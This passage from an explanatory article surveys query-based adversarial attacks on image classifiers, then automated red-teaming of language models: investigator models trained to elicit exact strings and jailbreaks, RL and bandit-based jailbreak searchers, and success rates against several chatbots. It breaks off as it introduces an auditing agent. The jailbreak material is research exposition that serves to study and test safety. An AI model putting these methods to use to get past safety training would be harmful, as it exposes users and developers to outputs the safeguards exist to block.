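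The same arithmetic applies under a limit on the ℓ2 norm, the straight-line distance. The best change is proportional to the weights, and a random change of equal length again has about 1/388 of its effect. Limits in different norms are hard to compare. Moving all 150,528 values by 0.05 gives an ℓ2 distance of 19.4, while tests with that norm often allow only 5. A third measure, ℓ0, counts the pixels that change, regardless of how much, so a searcher may turn a few pixels bright green but must leave the rest alone.

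### Is linearity the cause?

The linear argument shows that high dimension is enough to make a classifier vulnerable, but it may not explain why real networks are vulnerable. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a linear classifier of digits, with no hidden layers, got 99.9% of altered images wrong, and that a single step computed as if the target were linear also fools deep networks. The digits could change by up to 0.25 per pixel, a large change that still leaves them readable to people. Szegedy and colleagues had pictured adversarial inputs as small pockets. On the linear account, as the survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) explains, they fill large regions, which are much easier to find by random search.

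The evidence against a strictly linear account is fairly strong. On a linear target, one step along the signs of the gradient is already the best possible, so the repeated steps of PGD should gain nothing. In practice they gain a good deal, which *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) gives as a reason to think that non-linearity matters. In many networks, the class scores are exactly linear within each region of input space, and the slope changes at the region's edge. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear account more directly and found that the line from an image to its altered version crossed more of these edges than a line in a random direction. Networks trained to resist attacks had fewer edges, the reverse of what one would expect if linearity were the flaw. However, the slope may change very little at each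 edge, so small changes to the input could still add up roughly as they do in a linear target.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, offer an explanation that does not depend on high dimension. A classifier can put large weights on features that hardly vary in the data, because this doesn't reduce its accuracy. For example, suppose a target has two inputs, where the first is 0 for one class and 1 for the other, and the second is always 0.5. The rule (x₁ − 0.5) + 20(x₂ − 0.5) classifies all of this data correctly, but lowering the second input by just over 0.025 turns a positive label negative. In such cases the boundary between the classes leans towards the data and passes very close to it. Because a linear boundary need not lean, the explanation fits the finding in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) that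 some linear classifiers do not suffer from adversarial examples. It can't be complete, because other researchers found adversarial images that stay within the natural variation of the data.

A third account attributes adversarial examples to the data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that images contain patterns that predict the class well but mean nothing to people, and that networks learn to use them. As their main evidence, they trained a network only on altered images, each with the wrong label that the alteration had produced, so that every label would look like a mistake to a person. The network still did well on ordinary images with correct labels. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) calls this result remarkable, because the network can only have learned from the imperceptible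 patterns. However, according to *On the Computational Entanglement of Distant Features in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023), these patterns are of little use in self-supervised and transfer learning, so they may be shortcuts tied to one way of training.

Researchers have not settled on one of these accounts, which are partly compatible. The features account concerns which patterns a network responds to, and the linear one concerns how thousands of tiny responses combine. Random search needs only that most small steps have a predictable effect, which is a weaker assumption than either account. In *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019) moved an image along randomly chosen directions and found that a ResNet-50's probability for the correct class fell almost in proportion to the distance. When they changed single pixel values, adding or subtracting lowered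 that probability for 73% of the directions they tried, compared with 98% for smooth, wave-like patterns spread over the whole image.

### How the Square Attack proposes changes

Andriushchenko and colleagues built the Square Attack from the basic loop by carefully choosing the starting point and the proposals. When each pixel value can change by at most ε, the attack works as follows.

1. The searcher covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, it raises or lowers each of the three colour channels by ε, at random.
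2. It looks up the current side length in a fixed schedule and picks a random place for a square of that size.
3. For each colour channel it picks plus or minus at random, and sets all the values in the square to the original image plus ε or minus ε. It trims any value that falls below 0 or above 1.
4. It queries the target, keeps the square only if the margin has fallen, and returns to step 2, as in the basic loop.

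Apart from the trimming, the search always changes every value by the full ε, either up or down. One reason comes from the linear argument, since changes of this size are best against a linear target. Limiting the changes this way also simplifies the search, because each value has two options instead of a continuous range.

The squares begin by covering 5% of the image, which gives them a side of 50 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. With 10,000 queries available, their area is halved after 10, 50, 200 and 1,000 queries and four more times after that, which leaves a side of 3 pixels. Large changes make fast progress while the pattern is still random, but later they usually make it worse. For a linear target with equal weights and a pattern with 60% of its signs right, redrawing 100 signs at random improves the score about 7% of the time, while redrawing 1,000 almost never does.

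The square shape suits the way convolutional networks process an image. These networks slide small filters over the picture, and each filter computes a weighted sum of the pixels in its window. The search has no access to the weights, but it can change every pixel in as many windows as possible. With 36 pixels to change and windows of 3 by 3, a 6 by 6 square contains 16 complete windows, a 3 by 12 strip contains 10, and scattered pixels usually contain none. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that, for a given number of pixels, a shape as close as possible to a square contains the most windows.

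Using the same sign throughout each channel exploits another regularity, the tendency of neighbouring pixels to have similar gradients. If the gradient is constant across a 50 by 50 square, 2,500 equal changes all push the same way, whereas 2,500 changes with random signs mostly cancel and have the net effect of only about 40.

This second regularity may matter more than the filters. The attack also worked on three networks with dilated convolutions, whose filters skip over pixels and so do not cover solid blocks. It succeeded on every image and needed between 48 and 86 queries on average, about as many as on ordinary convolutional networks.

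### What the convergence proof covers

Andriushchenko and colleagues also prove that a random search of this kind converges, meaning that with enough steps the expected slope of the score becomes arbitrarily small somewhere along its path. The bound on that slope shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of steps. The search can reach a flat spot while the label is still correct, so convergence does not guarantee success.

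The proof requires that the random changes have some expected overlap with every possible direction, and the Square Attack's proposals do not meet this condition. Suppose the gradient alternates between +1 and −1 like a checkerboard. A square of one colour with an even side covers as many positive entries as negative ones, so its effect cancels exactly wherever it lands, and a search that could only propose such squares could not detect the slope. The formula printed in the paper for this counterexample does not quite cancel, but a checkerboard does.

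The proof therefore covers a variant that draws a separate sign for every value in the square. It also assumes that the score is smooth and the size of the change is unlimited, but many networks' scores are not smooth, and real attacks limit the change. The variant needs about twice as many queries as the final algorithm, which lacks the guarantee. Checkerboard gradients are possible in theory, but the tested networks evidently did not have them, and the final algorithm is faster because it relies on their absence.

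### Results on ImageNet

The main test used 1,000 ImageNet images, allowed up to 10,000 queries per image, and counted any wrong label as a success. Failure rates and query counts include only images that the network originally classified correctly, and the query counts also exclude failed attacks. People can see the changes at ε = 0.05, so Andriushchenko and colleagues repeated the test at ε = 4/255 (about 0.016), where the changes are imperceptible.

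| Network | Failure rate at 0.05 | Average queries | Median queries | Failure rate at 4/255 | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.0% | 31 | 1 | 0.5% | 424 | 115 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 73 | 11 | 0.3% | 652 | 213 |
| Inception v3 | 0.3% | 197 | 24 | 5.4% | 1,013 | 391 |

The median of 1 for VGG-16 means that the stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the images. The calculation that a single draw of noise nearly always fails doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the signs of the noise are unrelated to the weights, and convolutional networks are very sensitive to stripes. Knowing something about the target's architecture can save hundreds of queries.

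On ResNet-50, the Square Attack needed 73 queries on average, while the next best attack, SignHunter, needed 129. Ten runs of the Square Attack with different random numbers gave an average of 72 queries, with a standard deviation of 2, so chance had little effect on the result.

An ablation study, which changes one part of a method at a time, shows which parts make it fast. Every version below attacked the ResNet-50 at ε = 0.05.

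| Shape of each change | Signs | Starting pattern | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | separate for every value | vertical stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered pixels | one per colour channel | vertical stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | separate for every value | vertical stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Rectangle | one per colour channel | vertical stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | one per colour channel | random | 91 | 26 |
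| Square | one per colour channel | horizontal stripes | 83 | 18 |
| Square | one per colour channel | vertical stripes | 73 | 11 |

Grouping the pixels together makes the largest difference. Rectangles of random proportions do nearly as well as squares, so compactness matters more than the exact shape. Every version in the table had a failure rate of 0.0% against this network, so a better proposal rule only reduces the number of queries the attack needs.

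For the targeted test, described in the paper's supplement, Andriushchenko and colleagues picked a random class for each image, attacked Inception v3 at ε = 0.05, and raised the limit to 100,000 queries. The attack succeeded every time but took 4,584 queries on average, 23 times as many as when any wrong label counted as success. It also needed a different score from the margin, which compares the chosen class with its strongest rival. With 1,000 classes, the strongest rival keeps changing, so a change to the image that helps against one rival may strengthen another. The search therefore maximised the probability of the chosen class, which depends on all the class scores at once.

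The Square Attack has to work differently under an ℓ2 limit of 5, because a larger change in one part of the image leaves less budget for the rest. Each proposal removes the change from one window of the image and uses the freed budget in another. This version failed on 0.7% of images against ResNet-50 when any wrong label counted as success, but on 33.5% in the targeted test against Inception v3, even with 60,000 queries. Bandits and SimBA failed on only about a quarter of the images in that targeted test, so the Square Attack's lead does not extend to every budget and goal.

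### Steps that are never taken back

Guo and colleagues' attack, SimBA, came out a year before the Square Attack's final version and is even simpler. The searcher picks a direction at random from a fixed list, all perpendicular to each other, and adds a small step in that direction to the image. If this does not lower the probability of the correct class, it tries subtracting the step, and if neither works, it leaves the image unchanged. It never uses a direction twice. Because adding often works, each step takes about 1.4 to 1.5 queries on average.

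Because the directions are perpendicular, the ℓ2 distance from the original image after T successful steps of size s is exactly s√T. With the step size of 0.2 that Guo and colleagues used, an ℓ2 limit of 5 allows 625 successful steps.

The directions can be individual pixel values or the wave-like patterns that lowered the probability more often in the measurements on ResNet-50. Guo and colleagues compared the two on 1,000 ImageNet images. The pixel version needed a median of 944 queries and succeeded on 98.6% of the images. The wave version, which uses only the smoothest patterns at first, needed a median of 582 but succeeded on slightly fewer images, 97.8%. Restricting the proposals sped up most attacks but made a few impossible. On the much smaller images of CIFAR-10, the wave patterns had no advantage, averaging 353 queries compared with 322 for pixels.

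SimBA also worked on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returned a list of labels for an image, each with a probability. The goal was to remove the top three labels. SimBA succeeded for about 70% of 50 images within 5,000 calls per image, which cost $7.50 at the time. The service labelled one altered picture of camera parts as a gun.

SimBA's weakness is that it can't undo a step, even one along a shallow slope, which uses as much of the allowed distance as a step along a steep one. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that SimBA's success rate stopped rising once the attack had used up that distance. Under an ℓ2 limit of 5, it failed on 12.7% of images against ResNet-50. On the images where SimBA, Bandits and the Square Attack all succeeded, SimBA needed 563 queries on average and the Square Attack needed 287.

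### Changing only a few pixels

*Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2022) adapted random search to an ℓ0 budget, under which the search may change k pixels to any colour. The search starts by setting each of k random pixels to one of the eight colours in which every channel is fully on or fully off. Each proposal restores some of these pixels to their original colours and recolours the same number of others. The share of pixels exchanged shrinks as the search goes on.

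Fifty pixels are 0.1% of a 224 by 224 image. After attacks limited to 50 pixels and 10,000 queries, VGG-16 misclassified 98.2% of images and ResNet-50 misclassified 95.8%, counting images they already got wrong before the attack. With 150 pixels, the attack succeeded on every image that VGG-16 had classified correctly, and took 171 queries on average. These results are surprising under the simplest linear account, in which all values have equal weight. Fifty pixels have 150 values, and changing each by the full range from 0 to 1 would have at most 2% of the effect of changing every value in the image by 0.05. Either 2% is enough, or real networks respond much more strongly to some pixels than to others.

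Random search even did better here than a version of PGD with full access to the network, which reached 87.0% on VGG-16 and 81.2% on ResNet-50. A gradient measures how the score responds to a small change in each pixel, but the task is to choose 50 of 50,176 pixels and change them drastically. Random search can handle this task without modification because it only needs to propose allowed inputs and compare their scores.

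Croce and colleagues also work out how many queries this takes for a linear target with d on-off inputs, when the searcher exchanges one input at a time. It wants k inputs that are all among the m most useful ones. If i of its inputs already qualify, it has to drop one of the k − i bad ones and pick one of the m − i good ones that it isn't using yet. Adding up the expected waiting times gives a total below

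(d − k) · k · (ln k + 2) / (m − k)

Random search is efficient only because an attack rarely needs the best solution. For 150,528 inputs and k = 50, it takes fewer than 3,000 queries to find 50 inputs among the best 10%. Finding exactly the best 50 would take about 12 million queries, while measuring every weight separately takes about 150,000.

The best-known attack with an ℓ0 budget is the one-pixel attack that Su, Vargas and Sakurai published in 2019. Each candidate consists of the pixel's two coordinates and its three colour values. The searcher keeps a population of candidates and creates a new one by adding a fraction of the difference between two candidates to a third. The new candidate replaces an old one if it scores better. With only five numbers to choose, the attack can search the whole image thoroughly, but changing one pixel is often not enough to change the label of a large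 photograph.

Genetic attacks use a population too, but each member is a complete altered image. GenAttack, by Alzantot and colleagues, combines two of the better images by taking some values from each, then adds random changes. Combining helps if the two images contain different useful changes. However, every member of each new generation needs a query, while the Square Attack uses all its queries to improve a single image.

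| Attack | What it may change | How it proposes a change |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | every value, by up to ε | recolours a random square and can overwrite earlier ones |
| SimBA | the whole image, within a total distance | adds or subtracts a step in a direction it has not used before |
| Sparse-RS | k pixels, to any colour | exchanges some of the chosen pixels for others |
| One-pixel attack | one pixel, to any colour | combines the positions and colours of earlier candidates |
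| GenAttack | every value, by up to ε | mixes two altered images and adds random changes |

### When the proposals do not suit the target

A rule for making proposals contains assumptions about the target and the allowed set, and the search slows down when they are wrong. Croce and colleagues measured this effect with adversarial patches, where the search chooses both the contents and the position of one small square of the image. They compared the Square Attack's stripes and recoloured squares with proposals designed for patches, which start from random squares and finish by adjusting one colour channel at a time. The mismatch made little difference here. For a 20 by 20 patch and 10,000 queries, the tailored rule raised the success rate on VGG-16 from 85.6% to 87.8%. In a harder task, where a single 50 by 50 patch had to get any image classified as a chosen class, the original rule did slightly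 better, with 72.9% against 70.8%, a difference within the variation between runs.

Vision transformers are a more serious test because they cut the image into a grid of patches and process the patches together, instead of using sliding filters. The Square Attack predates these networks, and Krone and colleagues suspected its stripes would lose their effect on them. The researchers compared it with SimBA and their own attack, RIBA. They ran each attack on 1,000 ImageNet images per network, allowing up to 10,000 queries per image and changes of at most 0.05 to each value.

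| Attack | Inception v3: success | Average queries | Median queries | ViT-B/16: success | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 84.8% | 1,567 | 1,021 | 80.4% | 1,154 | 690 |
| Square Attack | 99.6% | 221 | 31 | 99.9% | 204 | 102 |
| RIBA | 99.2% | 239 | 66 | 100% | 311 | 79 |

The Square Attack's median was three times as high on the transformer (ViT-B/16) as on the convolutional network, which fits the suspicion about the stripes. But its average was slightly lower on the transformer, and it failed on only one image in a thousand. So the transformer seems to prevent the quick successes at the start without making the rest of the search harder. The two networks also differ in other ways, so running the attack on the transformer with a different starting pattern would show whether the stripes are the cause. On the transformer, RIBA had a lower median than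 the Square Attack but an average 1.5 times as high, so neither attack is clearly better there.

RIBA's advantage is on difficult images. On the hardest 5% for each attack against Inception v3, RIBA needed a median of 1,484 queries and the Square Attack 2,442. Random search uses the result of a failed proposal only to reject it, while RIBA trains on every result. That information becomes valuable late in a long search, when most proposals fail.

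How a search scores candidate inputs can matter as much as how it proposes them. RIBA compares the logarithms of the class probabilities, which magnifies small changes when a probability is close to 0. Using logarithms reduced the average number of queries it needed on CIFAR-10 from 579 to 107.

There is less evidence on adversarially trained networks. RIBA matched PGD on one that is among the most robust on a public leaderboard for CIFAR-10, but its successful attacks took 1,117 queries on average, ten times as many as on an undefended network. Krone and colleagues did not run the Square Attack in this test, so RIBA can't be compared with random search here. On an older robust network for handwritten digits, the Square Attack reduced accuracy to 88.25%, almost the same as the 88.13% reached by the best attack with full access. But Andriushchenko and colleagues gave it 50 fresh starts of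 20,000 queries each, or up to a million queries per image, which is feasible for someone testing their own model but hardly for a customer of a web service.

Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. Croce and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network that had been adversarially trained against changes within an ℓ2 limit. When their search could instead recolour 24 of an image's 1,024 pixels, the network got 85.7% of the images wrong.

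## Training one model to write inputs for another

A language model reads a prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A searcher can only swap, add or remove whole tokens, so there is no equivalent of making a pixel slightly brighter. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible prompts of ten tokens. There is also no obvious perturbation budget, because adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning and a complete rewording can preserve it. Researchers therefore often define the allowed set by how a prompt reads, such as by requiring fluent text that a user might write.

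The chosen output is also harder to specify for a language model than for an image classifier. A classifier picks from a list of classes, but a language model can write almost anything, so whoever sets up the search must first define which responses count.

### Exact strings and rubrics

Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, distinguish two versions of the task. In string elicitation, the chosen output is an exact text y, and the searcher looks for the prompt x that maximises

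p(y | x)

which is the probability that the target responds to x with y. The target writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token, so p(y | x) is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in y. Suppose y is "over the lazy dog" and x is "The quick brown fox jumps". If the four words have probabilities of 0.95, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.99, the product is 0.90. Papers usually report the logarithm, here about −0.10, where 0 would mean certainty.

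Computing this score requires the target's token probabilities but not its gradients. The score can guide a search long before the target writes y, much as the margin does for images. Once p(y | x) exceeds one half, every token in y has a probability above one half, so a target that always picks the most likely token will write y.

Rubric elicitation accepts any response that meets a description, which consists of a question R about the response and the wanted answer a. A judge model reads the response y, and the score is the probability p(a | R, y) that it assigns to a. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the wanted response supports the false belief that matadors wave red capes because the colour angers bulls. The searcher found a prompt that asks which sights and sounds matadors use to provoke the bull, and the target replied that the cape's movement and colour stimulate the bull's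 instinct to charge.

### A fresh search or a trained searcher

The best-known white-box search for prompts is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023. Gradients estimate the effect of small changes, and replacing a token is never a small change, so GCG uses the gradient only to shortlist replacements for each token, then tests them on the target and keeps the best. The search has to be rerun for every new output, and the prompts it finds are often gibberish, which makes them easy to detect. In *Claudini* (2026), AI coding agents designed new search algorithms of this kind, mostly by recombining and tuning published ones, and the best of them outperformed more than 30 existing methods.

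A trained searcher does most of its computation once, during training. It can then write prompts for a new output immediately, because it has learned what tends to work on the target model.

In an early example from DeepMind, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, as the searcher in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. The target was the same model with instructions to act as a chatbot, and a smaller classifier judged whether its replies were offensive. At first the searcher wrote questions by continuing a list of questions to ask someone, without any feedback. This was random guessing, but with fluent questions instead of random strings. Of 500,000 questions, 18,444 (3.7%) drew an offensive reply.

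Perez and colleagues used these results to improve the questions in several ways. They put successful questions into the searcher's prompt as examples, favouring the best, so that a question scoring 0.9 was about 3,000 times as likely to be picked as one scoring 0.1. They also trained the searcher further on the questions that had worked. The most effective method was reinforcement learning, with a reward that rose with the classifier's confidence that the reply was offensive. Of the resulting questions, more than 40% drew an offensive reply, but 78% contained the word "invisible", as in asking what someone would do if they were invisible.

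This narrowing is called mode collapse. To limit it, the training penalized the searcher for diverging from the original model. With a somewhat stronger penalty, the searcher's questions were about as varied and effective as those written by paid human testers.

### Learning to work backwards

Li and colleagues trained a model, which they call an investigator, to take a desired response as input and write a prompt meant to make the target model produce it. In most tests, both the investigator and the target were versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They trained the investigator in three stages.

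1. The researchers run the target on a large collection of ordinary prompts and record its responses. They then swap each pair around and train the investigator to predict the prompt from the response.
2. The investigator writes several prompts for each of a new set of strings. For each prompt, the target gives the probability of the wanted string, and further training makes the better prompts more likely and the worse ones less likely.
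3. The researchers train further investigators, starting again from the result of stage 1, with a penalty for writing prompts that the earlier investigators would have written.

Stage 1 runs the target on ordinary prompts and trains the investigator to recover each prompt from the response. This data is easy to collect because getting a response to a prompt takes one run of the target, while finding a prompt for a given response takes a search. Its prompts are usually on the right subject, but they often fail to produce the exact string because the investigator has only learned to imitate ordinary prompts.

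Stage 2 uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method for training a model on pairs of better and worse outputs. For each pair it maximises

log σ( β log [q(x₁ | y) / q₀(x₁ | y)] − β log [q(x₂ | y) / q₀(x₂ | y)] )

Here q is the investigator, q₀ is a copy of it made before the update, x₁ is the better prompt and x₂ is the worse one. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The expression rises as the better prompt gains probability relative to the worse one, and a small β lets the investigator move further from the copy. Like random search, this method only uses information about which of two inputs scored higher.

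### Why the reward leads to one strategy

A prompt can elicit "over the lazy dog" in at least two ways. It can ask for the string directly, as in "Repeat after me: over the lazy dog", or it can start the sentence with "The quick brown fox jumps" and let the target model continue. Suppose the first prompt works with probability 0.99 and the second with 0.90. An investigator model that only maximises the average log-probability of the string should always write the first, even though the second is nearly as good. Asking the target to repeat a string also works for most other strings.

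DPO slows this a little, because it keeps the investigator near its starting point. In theory, one round gives each prompt a probability proportional to its old probability times p(y | x)^(1/β). If β is 0.1 and the two prompts start out equally likely, the probability of repetition rises to 72%. But in Li and colleagues' algorithm, each round starts from the result of the previous one, so the advantage compounds. After 15 rounds, as in their jailbreak tests, the probability of continuation would be less than one in a million. Real training is messier than this calculation, but in some of their runs the investigator did end up writing mostly requests to repeat.

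Li and colleagues therefore add terms for variety and fluency to the objective:

average of log p(y | x) + β₁ H(q) − β₂ H(q, p)

H(q) is the entropy of the investigator's prompts, which is high when the investigator spreads its probability over many prompts. H(q, p) is high when the target assigns those prompts low probability as text. If β₁ and β₂ are both 1, the ideal investigator writes each prompt x with probability proportional to p(x) · p(y | x). By Bayes' rule, that probability is p(x | y), the probability that x came first given that y followed. In the example, repetition would get 52% and continuation 48% if both were equally likely as text.

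Ordinary DPO has only one β, so it can't give variety more weight than fluency. The third stage solves this with the Frank–Wolfe method, a general optimisation technique from 1956 that repeatedly solves a simplified version of a problem and averages the solutions. The simplified problem here is DPO with the reward

log p(y | x) − λ log q̄(x | y)

where q̄ is the average of the investigators so far and λ is β₁ − β₂. Suppose the first investigator writes the repetition prompt 99% of the time and the continuation 1% of the time. With λ = 0.5, the repetition now has a reward of −0.005 and the continuation a reward of 2.2, so the second investigator learns to write continuations. At the end, the combined searcher draws its prompts from all the investigators.

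Mode collapse remains a problem for other models trained to write these inputs. *Active Attacks* (2025) reports that competing reinforcement-learning methods had trouble overcoming it even with extra training. The paper's method, which samples from many different groups of successful prompts, found more varied failures with 6% more training time.

### Success rates on exact strings

Li and colleagues first tested the method on harmless web text. They used the target to continue 4,096 passages, then used the investigator to generate prompts meant to produce the same continuations. In the table, log-probabilities closer to 0 are better, and higher entropy means more varied prompts.

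| Investigator | Average log-probability | Best of several prompts | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 only | −1.229 | −0.844 | 0.897 |
| First round (DPO) | −0.922 | −0.621 | 0.400 |
| Second round | −1.406 | −1.067 | 2.578 |
| Third round | −1.255 | −0.885 | 1.662 |
| Fourth round | −1.015 | −0.599 | 1.088 |
| All four combined | −1.150 | −0.528 | 1.432 |

In the first round, the searcher mostly learned to repeat the text. In the second, it began its prompts with a list of facts about the subject, and in the third, it wrote natural lead-ins. The combined searcher does worse than DPO on average but better when it can try several prompts, so variety helps only when the searcher gets more than one attempt. The entropy listed for the combined searcher is exactly the mean of the four entropies above it in the table. A mixture of different strategies has at least that much entropy, so the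 table probably understates the combined searcher's variety.

In this test, training took about 1.5 million runs of the target: a million for the first stage and 500,000 to compare prompts. That averages 366 runs for each of the 4,096 test strings, and the average would fall with every additional string. For someone who needs only one output, a fresh search is likely to take fewer runs.

The jailbreak tests, which measure whether the investigator can get around a model's safety training, used AdvBench, a public collection of harmful sentences and requests. After the first stage alone, the investigator got the target to write 2.6% of 574 harmful sentences word for word. After DPO, it succeeded on 98.8%. On 50 harmful requests, the success rate rose from 42% to between 98% and 100%, depending on the run. For these requests, the investigator tried to elicit the opening of a compliant answer.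 A target can write such an opening and then continue with something harmless, so the reward also included a judge model's harmfulness rating.

Li and colleagues report that their method significantly outperforms GCG, which had success rates of 57% on the sentences and 56% on the requests. However, they acknowledge that GCG's figures come from an older target model, Llama 2, and different test data. Another attack that starts a new search for each request, by Andriushchenko and colleagues, also reached 100% on the requests. The trained searcher has the advantage over that attack of producing short prompts in natural language.

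The high success rates also depend on how the tests worked. The investigator wrote 25 prompts for each output, and only the prompt most likely to produce that output counted. If each prompt had an independent 16% chance of working, at least one of the 25 would work 98.7% of the time, so the success rates are weak evidence of how reliable a single prompt is. Li and colleagues also made the DPO training examples by asking a language model for variations on items from the test sets. The investigator therefore trained on strings similar to those in the tests, and its success on unrelated strings could be lower.

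Li and colleagues also tried the prompts on other models. The last column below comes from an investigator that started from synthetic conversations (UltraChat) instead of real users' chats (WildChat).

| Target | Harmful sentences | Harmful requests | Harmful requests, synthetic start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (used in training) | 98.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.8% | 98% | 88% |
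| GPT-4o, prompt as system message | 10.6% | 28% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, prompt as user message | 9.4% | 16% | 8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.9% | 26% | 0% |

The prompts transferred well within the Llama family but much less well outside it. Li and colleagues made the comparison in the last column because WildChat might contain human-written attacks. Without such examples, the investigator still defeated the Llama target but had almost no success on GPT-4o and Claude. Eight percent of 50 requests is only four successes. Much of the transfer to other companies' models may therefore have come from tricks that people had already found.

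The investigator can be much smaller than the target. One with 1 billion parameters elicited all of the harmful sentences from the 8-billion-parameter target and succeeded on 84% of the requests.

### Success rates on rubrics

For rubrics, Li and colleagues split the search between two models. The first writes a response that meets the description, and the second writes a prompt to elicit that response, which turns the problem back into string elicitation. Training a single model to go directly from the description to a prompt was no better than skipping DPO. Both had a mean score of −1.13 from the judge, compared with −0.70 for the two-step version.

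The first rubric test used 3,600 wrong answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. In 85.2% of cases, at least one of 25 prompts got the target to support the wrong answer. The second test used 3,804 descriptions of abnormal behaviour from a psychiatric manual and had a success rate of 80.7%. The first stage of training alone reached 81.7% and 75.5%, so the later stages added far less here than for harmful sentences.

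Pooling the prompts from three rounds raised the success rate on misconceptions to 93%, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that different strategies suit different outputs. But pooling also tripled the number of tries to 75, so a fairer comparison would give a single investigator 75 tries.

Some of these successes are also weak evidence that the target holds a false belief. For example, the investigator got the target to support the claim that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires by writing the opening of a first-person horror story, which the target continued.

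Li and colleagues trained a searcher on a particular set of goals for each task. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) instead trains one searcher on many kinds of goal, using a judge that adapts to each. It reports that the training also improved attacks on kinds of goal not in the training data, even though the searcher itself had safety training.

### Choosing instructions with a bandit

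Another method leaves the writing to an ordinary language model and learns only which instructions to give it. WildTeaming, a system from 2024, randomly picks a harmful request and one or more tactics, such as a fictional setting, from a large collection gathered from the internet. An attacker model then turns them into a prompt. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses 50,500 requests and 13,311 tactics from the same collection but replaces the random choice with a learned one. These requests and tactics allow more than 8 trillion combinations of one request and two tactics.

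A contextual bandit makes the choice. This algorithm repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a result only for that option. It uses the options' features to predict the results of those it has not tried.

1. The program draws 500 combinations at random.
2. A small neural network predicts how likely each one is to succeed, and the algorithm calculates how uncertain that prediction is.
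3. For each combination, the algorithm draws a random number from a normal distribution centred on the prediction, with a spread that reflects the uncertainty. It picks the combination with the highest number.
4. The attacker writes a prompt from that combination, the target responds, and a judge model decides whether the attack succeeded. The network then trains on the result.

The random draw in step 3, known as Thompson sampling, balances reusing what works with trying something new. Suppose one combination has a predicted success rate of 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and another has 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.30. The algorithm picks the second over the first about a quarter of the time. If the second combination fails, the predicted success rate and the uncertainty both fall for it and for similar combinations.

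The network has only 2,201 weights when there is one tactic. It can learn quickly because it receives each request or tactic as ten numbers, chosen so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. The program blocks every combination that has already worked, so the algorithm can't repeat a success.

Zymet and colleagues compared this with random combination over 10,000 trials on each of three targets. The "subtle" bandit has a setting that keeps its uncertainty high, so it explores more, while the "aggressive" one concentrates on what has worked. The table shows how many attacks succeeded and, in brackets, how many different requests were among them.

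| Target | Random combination | Subtle bandit | Aggressive bandit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2,521 (2,408) | 3,626 (3,021) | 5,673 (2,613) |
| Llama-3-70B | 876 (864) | 1,552 (1,321) | 4,500 (1,052) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1,830 (1,763) | 2,465 (2,240) | 5,579 (1,900) |

The aggressive bandit had five times as many successes against Llama-3-70B as random combination but covered only 22% more requests. It mostly found new tactics for requests that already worked. The subtle bandit had far fewer successes but covered 53% more requests than random combination. It would be more useful to a developer who wants to know which kinds of requests succeed.

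The comparison in the table used one tactic per prompt, which allows about 670 million combinations rather than 8 trillion. A further test used three tactics, which allows about 10¹⁷ combinations, and the aggressive bandit still had about twice as many successes as random combination. Against Llama-3.3-70B, the bandit had fewer successes with three tactics than with one (3,711 compared with 5,579), but they covered more distinct requests (2,725 compared with 1,900).

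The bandit's training also carried over to other targets. After training on Mistral-7B, the aggressive version succeeded in 25.4% of 5,000 trials against Llama-3-70B without further training, compared with 8.8% for random combination. The subtle version did better against Llama-3-70B after training on Mistral-7B (18.4%) than while training on Llama-3-70B itself (15.5%), probably because the second figure includes the early trials, when the bandit had learned very little.

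Zymet and colleagues also report success on 100% of the requests in HarmBench, a public benchmark, against Mistral-7B and on 93.4% against Llama-3-70B. The best earlier method in their comparison succeeded on 97.6% and 67.2%. But the bandit had up to 150 attempts per request, and they didn't include random combination in this comparison. Even with an 8.8% chance of success per attempt, 150 independent attempts would almost always include a success. Random combination would probably do worse than this calculation suggests, because requests differ in difficulty, but the benchmark results don't show how much the learned choice contributed.

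All three targets were open models, and the main comparison relied on a single judge model, Llama-Guard-2. Zymet and colleagues acknowledge that it may have counted some failures as successes and some successes as failures. A learned searcher can also learn to favour prompts that the judge wrongly counts as successes, while random combination has no such tendency. Each run took between 70 and 120 GPU hours, almost all of it used by the language models, so the bandit took about as long as random combination.

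### Auditing agents

These searchers write a single prompt, but some failures appear only after several turns of conversation or when the target can use tools. Auditing agents search for such failures. In Anthropic's open-source program *Petri* (2025), one language model, the auditor, holds whole conversations with the target. The auditor needs no special training and follows a general prompt and a seed instruction, which is a short, human-written description of a scenario. For example, the target might work for a company and discover wrongdoing in the company's files.

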